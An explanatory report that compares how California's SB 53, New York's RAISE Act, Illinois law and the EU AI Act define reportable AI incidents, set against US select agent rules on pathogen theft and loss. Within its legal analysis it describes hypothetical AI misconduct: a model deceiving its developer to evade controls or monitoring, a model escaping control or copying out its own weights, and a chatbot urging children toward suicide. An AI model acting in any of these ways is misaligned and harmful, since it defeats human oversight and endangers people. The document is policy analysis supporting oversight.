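# What counts as a reportable incident under AI safety laws and pathogen rules

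## The reporting regimes and the parts of an incident definition

Mandatory incident reporting is a legal duty to tell a public authority about certain failures. US laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens have had such a duty for more than twenty years. The laws that impose one on companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) date from 2024 and later. All of these rules depend on a definition of which events must be reported. If an event falls outside the definition, the company or laboratory does not have to report it, however serious its staff think it was.

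California's legislators gave their reasons for requiring incident reports in the opening findings of SB 53, the state's law on advanced AI. They wrote that prompt reports keep authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety" and help the government respond if a model develops threatening capabilities (archived in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). The European Commission lists early detection, accountability, quick action and public trust as reasons for the EU's rules in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, puts more weight on learning. Officials may lock in poor policy if they act too early or leave the public exposed if they wait. The study argues that SB 53 eases this dilemma by bringing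 out evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy.

These aims do not all require the same reports. An emergency office needs to hear about injuries in time to respond. Anyone trying to learn how systems fail also needs to hear about near misses, the failures that could have caused harm but did not. Much of the disagreement over definitions comes from different views about which of these two readers the report is for.

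### Who reports, and to whom

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires frontier developers to report any "critical safety incident", a term that covers four categories of failure. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model, which is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. All frontier developers must report incidents, but the law's heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which runs a confidential portal that members of the public can also use, as its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* explains. Each report gives the date, a short plain description, the reasons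 the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the office will send the governor and the legislature an anonymized yearly summary.

New York's counterpart is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed the final, amended version in March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of 6 December 2026 developers do not yet have to report incidents under it. Its computing and revenue thresholds and its four categories of incident are the same as California's, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Reports will go to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which can add reporting requirements by regulation. The act's coverage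 is slightly narrower than California's. It applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts accredited universities doing academic research, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. SB 53 has no exemption for universities and no express limit to developers based in California.

Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's act, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication. Developers will report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Illinois uses the same incident definition as California. Much of that definition depends on the concept of catastrophic risk, and *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine,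 2026) calls the Illinois version of that concept "virtually identical" to California's. Points about California's wording therefore mostly apply to all three states.

John Bailey compares the three laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI). He considers mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. A federal bill of July 2026, the FRONTIER Act, would displace the incident reporting provisions of all three state laws, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post adds that the draft's bar on state laws would survive even if a court struck down the federal transparency duties.

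The EU AI Act contains two reporting duties, both of which use the term "serious incident". The Act's definition, quoted in DLA Piper (2025), covers any mishap or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" causes one of a list of harms. Article 55 binds providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most powerful models. agentliability-eu.pages.dev's *EU AI Act Article 3* gives the threshold as 10^25 training operations, which is a tenth of the American figure. These providers report to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities. They must also track relevant information before anything has gone wrong. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's reason is that by the time a provider notices an incident, the traces leading up to it are scattered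 and easy to lose or overwrite.

Article 55 and the rest of its chapter have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the current text of *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* on ai-act-law.eu. The provision on fines for providers of general-purpose models followed a year later. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed other parts of the Act but not Article 55. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, on euaiact.com, confirms that the duties on general-purpose models still apply.

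Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, which are classified by their purpose. The listed uses include hiring, education, law enforcement and migration, and safety components of certain regulated products also count. Providers report to national market surveillance authorities, which police product safety, but the provider of a system under the AI Office's exclusive supervision reports directly to that office, as Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* notes. Published guides give different start dates for Article 73. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* and Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* give 2 August 2026. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives 2 December 2027 for systems with a listed use and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products.

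The disagreement comes from the structure of the Act. The Omnibus postponed three sections of Chapter III, which contain the rules for classifying a system as high-risk and the main duties of its provider. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so on paper the general date of 2 August 2026 applies to it. But a duty on providers of high-risk systems binds nobody until the rules that make a system high-risk apply. The later dates therefore seem right in practice, and a recital of the amending law supports them. In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Parliament and Council ask for matching rules on machinery, including a version of Article 73, by 2 August 2028, to coincide with the start of the high-risk rules. On 6 December 2026, Article 73 therefore formally applies but covers few systems, if any. The lawmakers blamed the delay on technical standards and national authorities that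 were not ready in time.

The pathogen rules are much older and are in force. They cover select agents, which are pathogens and toxins that the US government lists because they could severely threaten public, animal or plant health. Examples include the Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax. A laboratory that holds a listed agent must register with the Federal Select Agent Program, run jointly by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS). If the laboratory discovers a theft, loss or release, it must report it immediately, using the form described in the Federal Select Agent Program's *APHIS/CDC Form 3*.

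### The five parts of a definition

The wording of these definitions varies considerably, but each must specify the same five things: what it covers, what kind of event counts, what further condition the event must meet, what it excludes, and who judges whether an event qualifies. Two simple accidents help distinguish these parts.

In a registered laboratory, a technician pricks her finger through her glove with a needle that has just been in an Ebola-infected animal. She goes into quarantine and never falls ill. At an AI company, an intruder copies the weights of a frontier model, which are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model on suitable hardware. Nobody finds any sign that the intruder has used them.

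Both accidents involve something the rules cover, since Ebola virus is on the list and the model is above California's computing threshold. Both are also types of events the rules cover. The select agent program counts an occupational exposure as a release, and SB 53 names the "exfiltration" of model weights, which means copying them out of the developer's systems.

The two regimes differ in the condition that makes an event reportable. The select agent rules use a containment condition, which is met once a barrier has failed or a worker has been exposed to the agent, even if no harm follows. The laboratory must therefore report the needlestick whether or not the technician falls ill. SB 53 attaches a harm condition to stolen weights, so the theft becomes a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Because nobody has been hurt, the developer need not report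 the copied file to California under that category.

The choice of condition also changes what the reporter has to find out. The laboratory has to establish that the needle went through the glove. The AI company, which is subject to the harm condition, would have to connect an injury, perhaps years later and in another country, with a copy of a file whose holder it may never identify. Harm would be easier to trace in the laboratory's case, because illness after a needlestick would appear within about three weeks, the longest usual incubation period for Ebola, in a person the laboratory is already observing.

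Three of SB 53's four categories include a harm condition. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. It requires no injury, but the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of a listed kind. This category is the closest of the four to a containment condition, although a failed control alone is not enough.

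In the EU, copying the file could be reportable. The Act's definition lists harms, and copying a file does not obviously cause any of them. But the Commission has also endorsed a voluntary Code of Practice for providers of the most powerful models, and act legal includes the exfiltration of weights among the serious cybersecurity breaches for which the reporting timetable sets a deadline. A company that follows the code would thus report a theft to the EU that it could lawfully leave unreported in California. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* attributes the code's additional coverage to a problem that the Commission has recognised, which is that legislators wrote the definition for AI systems and it fits frontier models badly.

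Exclusions remove events that would otherwise qualify. Under SB 53, a company does not have to report deception that occurs during an evaluation designed to provoke it. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. Other wording in a definition can have the same effect. If the intruder at the AI company were a security firm hired to test its defences, the event would not qualify, because the access would not be "unauthorized".

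The last part of an incident definition is who judges whether an event meets it. In all these regimes, the organisation that had the failure decides first, and it usually also holds the evidence. A technician knows when a needle has gone into her finger, but copying a file leaves the original in place, so a developer may have only an odd entry in a network log that someone on its staff has to interpret. California's public reporting channel is only a partial check on the developer's decision, because the Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public.

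### What coverage settles in advance

Coverage gets the least attention of the five parts, but it rules out many cases before anyone asks about harm or containment. If the needle had been in an animal infected with tuberculosis, the wound would be the same and the technician could become seriously ill. But the laboratory would not have to report a release to the select agent program, because the bacterium that causes tuberculosis is not a select agent. The laboratory may still have duties under workplace safety rules.

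The computing threshold works the same way. A model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations is at six times the EU's threshold but well below California's. If it caused a death after escaping its developer's control, SB 53 would encourage the developer to report the incident but would not require it. Later training can move a model over California's threshold, because the count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which adjust an existing model. A developer that used 9 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning would have a frontier model, because the total is 1.1 × 10^26.

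Each reporting regime covers particular people as well as particular systems. SB 53 puts the duty to report on whoever trained the model, so a hospital or bank that only uses one has no duty to report, even if its staff saw the failure first. The EU's high-risk rules, once they apply, will classify systems by their use. A simple program that ranks job applicants can be high-risk however little computing power went into it, while size alone does not make a far more capable general-purpose model high-risk.

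California's legislators recognized the limits of their threshold, writing in their findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need further legislation. In the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), Michelle Lopes Maldonado writes that a threshold set too broadly burdens relatively benign models with needless regulation, while one set too narrowly leaves out dangerous models. She adds that a fixed number tends to become outdated as better training methods get more capability from the same amount of computing.

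SB 53 requires a yearly review of its definition of a frontier model, and the state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change it. The department has to consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Those criteria favour a test such as a count of operations or a published list like those used for pathogens. Neither measures danger directly, but both let a developer or laboratory check before an accident whether the rules cover it. That is hard to do when the test depends on how dangerous a model or microbe proves to be.

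## Harm as a condition for reporting

Once a model is above California's computing threshold, its developer's duty to report a failure depends mostly on whether the failure hurt anyone. SB 53, in the copy archived by AGORA, defines a critical safety incident as any one of four events:

1. Someone accesses, modifies or copies a frontier model's weights without authorization, and death or bodily injury results.
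2. Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
3. Someone dies or suffers bodily injury because of a loss of control of a frontier model.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The first three categories require harm that has already happened. The categories for weights and loss of control require death or bodily injury but set no minimum severity, so a broken wrist would be enough. The catastrophic-risk category requires only "harm", and the definition of catastrophic risk includes property damage. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, an investigation of the bill's late amendments, is therefore nearly right, but not exact, in reporting that all three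 require injury or death.

An injury to one person can therefore make an incident reportable if it results from stolen weights or a loss of control. If a model injures people in any other way, the incident has to fall under the catastrophic-risk category, which has much higher thresholds.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers only foreseeable and material risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. In that incident the model must do one of three things:

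- give expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The wording seems to add deaths and serious injuries together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would pass the threshold. The act does not say what makes an injury serious. Property can be "tangible or intangible", which plausibly includes data, but a fall in share value does not count. If a cyberattack destroyed $400 million worth of data and cut the victim's market value by $5 billion, the damage under SB 53 would be $400 million.

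The single-incident rule is hard to apply to software, which can repeat the same act many times. Suppose a model acting without supervision defrauds 600 companies of $2 million each. The total is $1.2 billion, but if each fraud is a separate incident, none comes close to the threshold. An earlier draft counted losses from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", which would have resolved the question. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that this wording was contradictory and greatly expanded the bill's scope. Its letter appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2025 analysis of the bill, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The enacted text keeps only "single incident", so a developer could argue that the legislature deliberately dropped schemes.

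The list of conduct leaves out some very large disasters. If a hacker used a frontier model to carry out an attack that caused $2 billion in damage, it would not qualify, because the hacker was supervising it. The July draft covered a model's capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", and crimes committed with "limited human intervention". The coalition replied that existing software tools can already do such things, and that the bill should focus on risks that only advanced AI adds.

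The catastrophic-risk category also omits ordinary mistakes. Suppose several hospitals rely on a frontier model to calculate drug doses, and a fault in an update kills 60 patients. The model has not helped to make a weapon, attacked a computer or evaded anyone's control. A dosing error is not normally murder either, although SB 53 does not explain what state of mind to attribute to a model when deciding whether its conduct would be a crime. SB 1047, an earlier California bill, did specify that the conduct should be treated as that of a human "with the requisite mental state". The deaths would probably fall outside the category, and the developer would then have to report them only if the fault amounted to a loss of control, a term the act does not define.

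### A chemical weapon that kills 40 people

Suppose a man with no training in chemistry asks a frontier model to help him make a nerve agent. The model's safeguards fail, and it corrects his mistakes until he succeeds. He releases the agent in a railway station, killing 40 people.

Only the catastrophic-risk category could apply, because nobody has stolen the weights, the model has done what its user asked, and it has not deceived its developer. The model's expert-level help with a chemical weapon fits that category, but the number of victims may not.

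If at least 11 survivors have serious injuries, the total is at least 51 and the developer must report. This would often be the case, because chemical attacks tend to injure more people than they kill. If fewer than 11 do, whether the developer must report depends on what it means for a risk to materialize.

On one reading, a risk that more than 50 people will be killed or seriously injured materializes only when more than 50 are, so 40 deaths are too few. On the other, the risk materializes when someone uses the weapon, whatever the final toll. The 40 deaths are then harm resulting from that event, and the category refers to "harm" without giving a number. Perhaps fewer people died because the wind changed or the station staff got people out quickly, but the model created the same risk.

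The first reading is closer to how people normally speak of a risk coming true, and it gives developers a definite number to work with. The second has some support elsewhere in the act, in a provision that the act be "liberally construed to effectuate its purposes". One of those purposes is to tell the authorities promptly about emerging risks.

The committee's later analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), prepared for a hearing on 11 September, also points towards a broader reading. It gives "the detection that their model helped develop a bioweapon" as an example of a critical incident. The example requires no deaths, so it does not really fit either reading of the text. The committee had used the same example in July and may have carried it over, but its staff evidently did not expect a developer to wait until more than 50 people had been harmed before reporting.

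The narrower reading probably fits the wording better. But a large developer would be unwise to rely on it, because failing to report can cost up to $1 million, while a report is short and exempt from public records requests.

Even with 51 victims, the developer would have two arguments left. One is that SB 53 excludes information anyone could find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. The developer could therefore point to a chemistry textbook but not to a rival's chatbot. This argument would be weaker here because the model identified what was going wrong in this man's own attempts, which no textbook covers.

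The developer could also argue that the risk was not foreseeable, perhaps because its tests had found the model incapable of such help. If that argument succeeded, the developer would not have to tell the state about the failures it had least expected.

Most of these difficulties would disappear if the man had run the model from stolen weights, because a single injury resulting from the theft would then make the incident reportable.

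### The European list of harms

The EU AI Act has no casualty threshold and no list of dangerous conduct. Under Article 3(49), an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system is a serious incident if it directly or indirectly leads to any of these results:

- someone's death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- a disruption to the running of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible;
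- a breach of the duties that EU law imposes to protect fundamental rights;
- serious damage to property or the environment.

One death is enough under the EU AI Act, so the number of deaths doesn't matter in either the nerve agent case or the dosing error case. Property damage has to be serious, but the Act does not name a sum. For injuries, the European threshold can be higher than the American one. A broken wrist resulting from a theft of model weights would satisfy SB 53 but might not count as serious harm to health under the Act.

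Three of the European results do not require anyone to be hurt. Serious harm to property or the environment is enough by itself. If a hiring system rejects applicants because of their ethnicity, its provider may have to report an infringement of fundamental rights. Disruption of infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible. If an AI system blacks out a city for six hours, the disruption is serious, but under the plain wording it may not count because the operator reversed it. If a patient dies because a hospital loses power during the blackout, the death makes the incident reportable anyway.

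The word "indirectly" matters most when a person makes a decision between the system's output and the harm. The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, published in September 2025, gives the example of an AI system that misreads a medical image. A doctor relies on the result and chooses the wrong treatment, and the patient is harmed. Under the draft, the system has indirectly led to the harm even though the doctor made the decision. The draft treats a bank's refusal of a loan after a faulty credit score similarly. Under Article 73, the duty to report begins once the provider has established a causal link or the reasonable likelihood of one.

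In the nerve agent case, the attacker used a correct output, unlike the doctor who trusted the model's misreading of a scan. The draft's examples do not establish that the model indirectly led to the deaths in both cases, though that is a natural reading. The examples also concern high-risk systems, so they guide providers of general-purpose models only by analogy.

The Act required the Commission to issue its guidance by 2 August 2025, and the draft came out almost two months later. The draft is not binding, and a final version may treat these examples differently.

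Article 73 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of AI medical devices to report only infringements of fundamental rights. If the software that misread the scan is itself a medical device, the patient's injury falls under the separate EU rules on devices. The same limit applies to certain other providers that already have equivalent reporting duties. A count of serious incidents under the AI Act would therefore omit some injuries that another regulator knows about.

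The two definitions differ widely in how they treat a death that follows a conversation with a chatbot. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, raised this case at the September hearing, recorded in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). He described models that had tried to get children to kill themselves, and said such a case "may or may not fall into the definitions in this bill". One death is far below the catastrophic-risk threshold, so reporting in California would depend on whether the chatbot's behaviour was a loss of control. Under the European definition, one death is serious enough, and the provider would need to consider whether its system had at least indirectly led to it.

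### Fitting the definition to general-purpose models

Article 3(49) refers to an AI system, but Article 55 puts its duty on the providers of models. A model is one component of a system, and the company that trained it may have no part in running the chatbot or medical service in which it caused harm. It is also unclear whether a model has malfunctioned if it answers a dangerous question as expected from its training.

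The safety and security chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice avoids both problems. A provider that follows the code must report an incident if it reasonably suspects that its model's involvement led, directly or indirectly, to one of the listed results. No malfunction is required, so the provider would have to report the nerve agent attack even if its model had worked as built. The code also specifies that serious harm to health can be mental or physical.

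The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches to the Act's list, and these are reportable even if they cause no injury or damage. They include a model copying out its own weights as well as theft by an intruder. Article 55 still binds a provider that has not signed the code, but the provider can argue that the Act's own list of harms is complete.

After a serious incident, the code also requires the provider to describe the chain of events, the evidence that its model was involved, and the root cause, including any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. The provider must add relevant patterns from its monitoring, such as data on near misses connected with the incident. The AI Office can therefore learn of near misses, but as background to an incident that was itself serious. The Commission's reporting template for general-purpose models gives providers a standard form for these reports.

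### How the American harm condition arose

The first California bill on frontier models did not require harm. SB 1047 used the term "artificial intelligence safety incident" for an event that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm". Critical harm meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from certain causes, along with other harms of comparable gravity. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) lists four ways in which the risk could rise:

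- a model acts autonomously in a way that no user requested;
- someone steals, misuses or accidentally releases the weights, or the weights "escape";
- technical or administrative controls fail critically;
- someone uses the model without authorization to cause or enable critical harm.

Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, describes the same four in the version that the legislature passed.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected mainly that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, whatever they were used for. He did not argue for waiting until someone was hurt. In his veto message, which the committee quotes at length, he wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action".

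New York's legislature used a similar test when it passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. According to the law firm Willkie (2025), a safety incident was either a known case of critical harm or an event that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Developers would have had to report both kinds.

In the July 2025 version of SB 53, Wiener dropped the general test of increased risk and listed specific events instead. Two of the four categories, loss of control and the materialization of a catastrophic risk, already required harm. The other two covered any unauthorized access to the weights and any deception of the developer outside an evaluation designed to provoke it, whether or not harm resulted.

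The committee broadened the bill that month. Its amendments cut the casualty threshold in the definition of catastrophic risk from more than 100 people to more than 50. They also added a fifth category, covering the first time a model reached a danger threshold that its developer had set. The state would then have learned of a dangerous ability before anything had gone wrong.

The amendments of 5 September went the other way. The table compares the successive texts.

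| Text | Stolen weights | Loss of control | Deception of the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | Reportable if the risk of critical harm demonstrably rises | Unrequested autonomous behaviour, or escape of the weights, under the same risk test | No separate category; a critical failure of controls counts under the same risk test |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | Reportable on demonstrable evidence of increased risk | Unrequested autonomous behaviour, or escape of the weights, under the same risk test | No separate category; a critical failure of controls counts under the same risk test |
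| SB 53, July 2025 | Always reportable | Must cause death, bodily injury, or damage to money or property | Reportable outside an evaluation designed to provoke it |
| SB 53 as enacted, and the RAISE Act as amended in 2026 | Must result in death or bodily injury | Must cause death or bodily injury | Must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |

The committee's September analysis says that the amendments narrowed some categories to events that "actually result in harm". The floor analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), repeats the sentence. This description is imprecise because only the weights category gained a harm requirement. The loss-of-control category already had one, which the amendments narrowed by removing property damage. The amendments also added a risk test to the deception category and removed the fifth category.

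The July text would have required a report if a model escaped its developer's control and caused $900 million in property damage without injuring anyone. The enacted text would not, because property damage no longer counts in the loss-of-control category, which now requires an injury, and the catastrophic-risk category requires more than $1 billion in damage.

SB 53's whistleblower protections, which are in the state's Labor Code, keep some broader wording. There the weights category also counts damage to property and covers foundation models below the computing threshold. But that chapter uses the term "critical safety incident" only to identify the employees it protects, those responsible for handling the risk of such incidents, so it does not expand what developers must report.

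The Assembly passed the amended bill by 59 votes to 7 on 12 September, a week after the new text appeared, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The Senate agreed the next day, and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

New York then dropped its own definition. Governor Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act unless California's text replaced it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). San Francisco Public Press reports that OpenAI and Leading the Future, a political action committee funded by technology investors, had lobbied her to align the two laws. The sponsors saved several provisions, but not the test of increased risk. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the 2025 article and adopts California's four categories almost word for word.

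### The reasons for and against

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains briefly that the September amendments narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Wiener told the hearing that he had worked with stakeholders and the governor's administration. Adam Billen of Encode AI, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, spoke of "good faith concerns about large developers". Neither said why a theft of model weights should have to injure someone before a developer must report it to the state. When San Francisco Public Press later asked Wiener about the late amendments in general, he said he could not recall the details.

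In its letter opposing the bill, the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, argued that the definition of catastrophic risk was too vague. It feared that companies would be investigated over "what a model might enable rather than what it has demonstrably done". Making injury a condition for reporting ties the duty to something that has demonstrably happened. The coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce, which also wrote to oppose the bill, wanted the legislature to "eliminate vague triggers" and concentrate on actual risks and harms. It also argued that developers could not feasibly report incidents in systems that other companies had built on their models.

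Confidentiality and cost are two more reasons for a narrow definition. The coalition warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might try to obtain the risk summaries that developers must send to the Office of Emergency Services. Detailed reports of security failures could attract the same people. The California Legislature's floor analysis estimates that the office's new duties may cost the state a few million dollars a year, depending on how many staff the office needs. A broader definition would presumably give them more to review.

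One argument against the change is that it conflicts with the expert report that SB 53 was meant to implement. That report, by Newsom's working group on frontier models, recommended a system for reporting adverse events and pointed to other fields in which governments collect reports of "near misses, and other unforeseen hazards". Requiring an injury excludes near misses. The committee's September analysis still says that reporting should allow people to deal with potential harms "before escalating into catastrophes", which is difficult if most reports can come only after someone has been hurt.

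Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early draft, made a related criticism of the whistleblower protections. She told San Francisco Public Press that an employee who wanted to warn of a danger in advance would need "a crystal ball" to show how much damage it would cause. A developer has a similar problem with the deception category, because it must judge whether an event demonstrates a greater risk of a disaster that has not happened.

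The complaint about vagueness is partly justified for SB 1047, which required a developer to decide whether an event had increased the risk of mass casualties. It applies much less to the July wording on stolen weights, because whether someone copied a file without permission is a fairly definite question. The September amendment added the harder question of whether the copying led to an injury.

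The objection about other companies' systems also fits poorly with the harm condition. Injuries will often happen among those companies' customers, where the developer of the underlying model can see least. The developer is more likely to discover a theft from its own servers.

Confidentiality and cost are more serious reasons, but they do not explain why reporting should depend on injury. The legislature could have limited the number of reports in other ways, for example by requiring them only when an intruder had copied a complete model.

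SB 53 gives the state some information before anyone is hurt. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law also protects employees who manage these risks from retaliation if they tell the attorney general about a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. But it doesn't require the summaries to describe any particular failure, and employees can choose not to report.

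## Theft and loss of pathogens and of model weights

A missing vial of anthrax bacteria must be reported immediately, but in California the theft of model weights must be reported only if someone is hurt. Legislators chose part of this difference. The rest exists because a thief can copy the weights and leave the original file in place, so nothing goes missing.

### Theft and loss in the select agent rules

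The laboratory's duty appears in three parallel sections of the US Code of Federal Regulations (CFR). 42 CFR 73.19 covers agents and toxins that threaten people, 7 CFR 331.19 covers those that threaten plants, and 9 CFR 121.19 covers those that threaten animals. APHIS and CDC's *Information Document for Report of Theft, Loss, or Release of Select Agents*, an older set of instructions for the reporting form, defines theft as the "unauthorized removal" of a select agent or toxin, and loss as a "failure to account for" one.

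Neither definition requires harm, a motive or a known culprit. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification of theft, loss, or release* (2005), a laboratory must report "even if the select agent or toxin is subsequently recovered", and even if it knows who was responsible. Its first notice names the agent, estimates how much disappeared and when, and identifies the room and the law enforcement agencies the laboratory has told or intends to tell. The laboratory must then submit a completed Form 3 within seven days.

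The line between theft and loss is not always clear. Suppose a student absent-mindedly takes a vial home in his coat pocket. This is a theft under the form's definition, because he removed the vial without authorization. USDA and HHS's *Report to Congress* (2021) describes theft as "unlawful taking", which suggests something more deliberate. If the student's mistake is not a theft, it becomes a loss as soon as the laboratory cannot account for the vial, so the laboratory has to report it either way.

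Some unregistered laboratories must also report theft or loss. If a hospital laboratory identifies the plague bacterium in a patient's sample, it normally has seven days to destroy the sample or transfer it to a registered laboratory. During that time it is exempt from most of the rules, but it must still keep the sample secure and report any theft or loss.

The missing item must also still be a select agent. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Overlap select agents and toxins* (2017) excludes agents that are no longer viable, so a missing tube of dead anthrax bacteria does not count as a loss. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List*, three species of *Brucella*, a bacterium that infects livestock and people, came off the list on 16 January 2025. Laboratories had to report a missing vial of *Brucella melitensis*, one of the three, only if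 they noticed it was missing before that date.

The pathogen rules cover organisms, toxins and certain genetic material, such as nucleic acids that can produce an infectious virus. They do not cover a computer file containing the virus's genome sequence, so a researcher who copies that file onto a memory stick has not stolen a select agent. Copying the file is the closest thing in a pathogen laboratory to copying model weights, but the rules set no precedent for reporting the theft of data.

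### How an inventory reveals a loss

A laboratory discovers most losses by checking its stock against its records, so the duty to report depends on a duty to keep records. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Records* requires an inventory of every select agent in long-term storage, including the strain, quantity, source, storage location, and each time someone removed or returned the material. The laboratory must also log who enters the rooms and when, explain any discrepancy in writing, and keep these records for three years.

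Each stored sample should have its own record, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Guidance on the Inventory of Select Agents and Toxins* (2022). However, samples from infected animals in the same experiment can share a reference number. In the guidance's example of 14 vials of mouse lung tissue, the shared record must still state that there are 14, so a count of 13 would show that one is missing.

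A laboratory must audit everything under a lead scientist's control when the material moves to another registered space, when the scientist arrives or leaves, and after any theft or loss. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Plan Guidance* lets staff count sealed containers instead of the vials inside them if the seals would show tampering. The program warns, though, that during an inspection the laboratory may have to open any or all of its archived containers and count every vial.

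The inventory requirement does not apply to working stock of pathogens, which is material in current use, typically for 30 days or less. If someone steals a tube from an incubator, the laboratory must report the theft, but it may have no inventory entry to show that the tube is missing. Toxins have no such exemption, and staff must record how much remains in each vial after every use.

An inventory also cannot reveal the theft or loss of a vial that nobody recorded. Learn Laws' *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* (2026), a training company's summary of a federal notice, reports at least 100 cases since 2003 in which select agents were found at facilities not registered to hold them. Some samples belonged to scientists who had left, and others had obsolete names on their labels. The CDC has proposed requiring anyone who finds such samples to report them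 immediately on a new form. The public comment period closed in November 2026.

A living microbe, like a computer file, can be stolen by copying it, and this kind of theft is the hardest to detect because the original stays in place. The inventory guidance describes a routine procedure in which a worker takes a concentrated vial of bacteria from storage, uses it to start several tubes of broth, and returns the vial. A dishonest worker could do the same and keep one of the tubes. The number of stored vials would not change, and the only evidence might be a log entry showing that an authorized person had used the vial.

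### Missing vials, counting errors and late packages

A laboratory has to report the loss of a pathogen even if it later recovers it. For example, the duty applies if the laboratory's records list 50 vials, its staff count 49, and they find the missing vial in the wrong rack after a two-day search.

The Federal Select Agent Program's *Report of a Release/Loss/Theft (APHIS/CDC Form 3)* has separate entries for recovered material. Laboratories must give the date of recovery, the estimated time the material was missing, and the date of the last inventory or audit. One sample answer for the time missing is "1 hour", so even a brief loss belongs on the form. The date of the last inventory sets an upper limit on the estimate. If a laboratory had not counted its vials for 11 months, a missing vial could have been misplaced or in someone else's possession for up to 11 months.

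A reported loss might also be a record-keeping error, such as a clerk writing 50 when there were only ever 49 vials. The program counts such errors as losses even though no vial is missing. Of the 13 losses reported for 2020, USDA and HHS attribute four to human error in accounting and nine to staff who destroyed samples by mistake but followed proper safety procedures. The FBI investigated all 13 and found no link to a crime.

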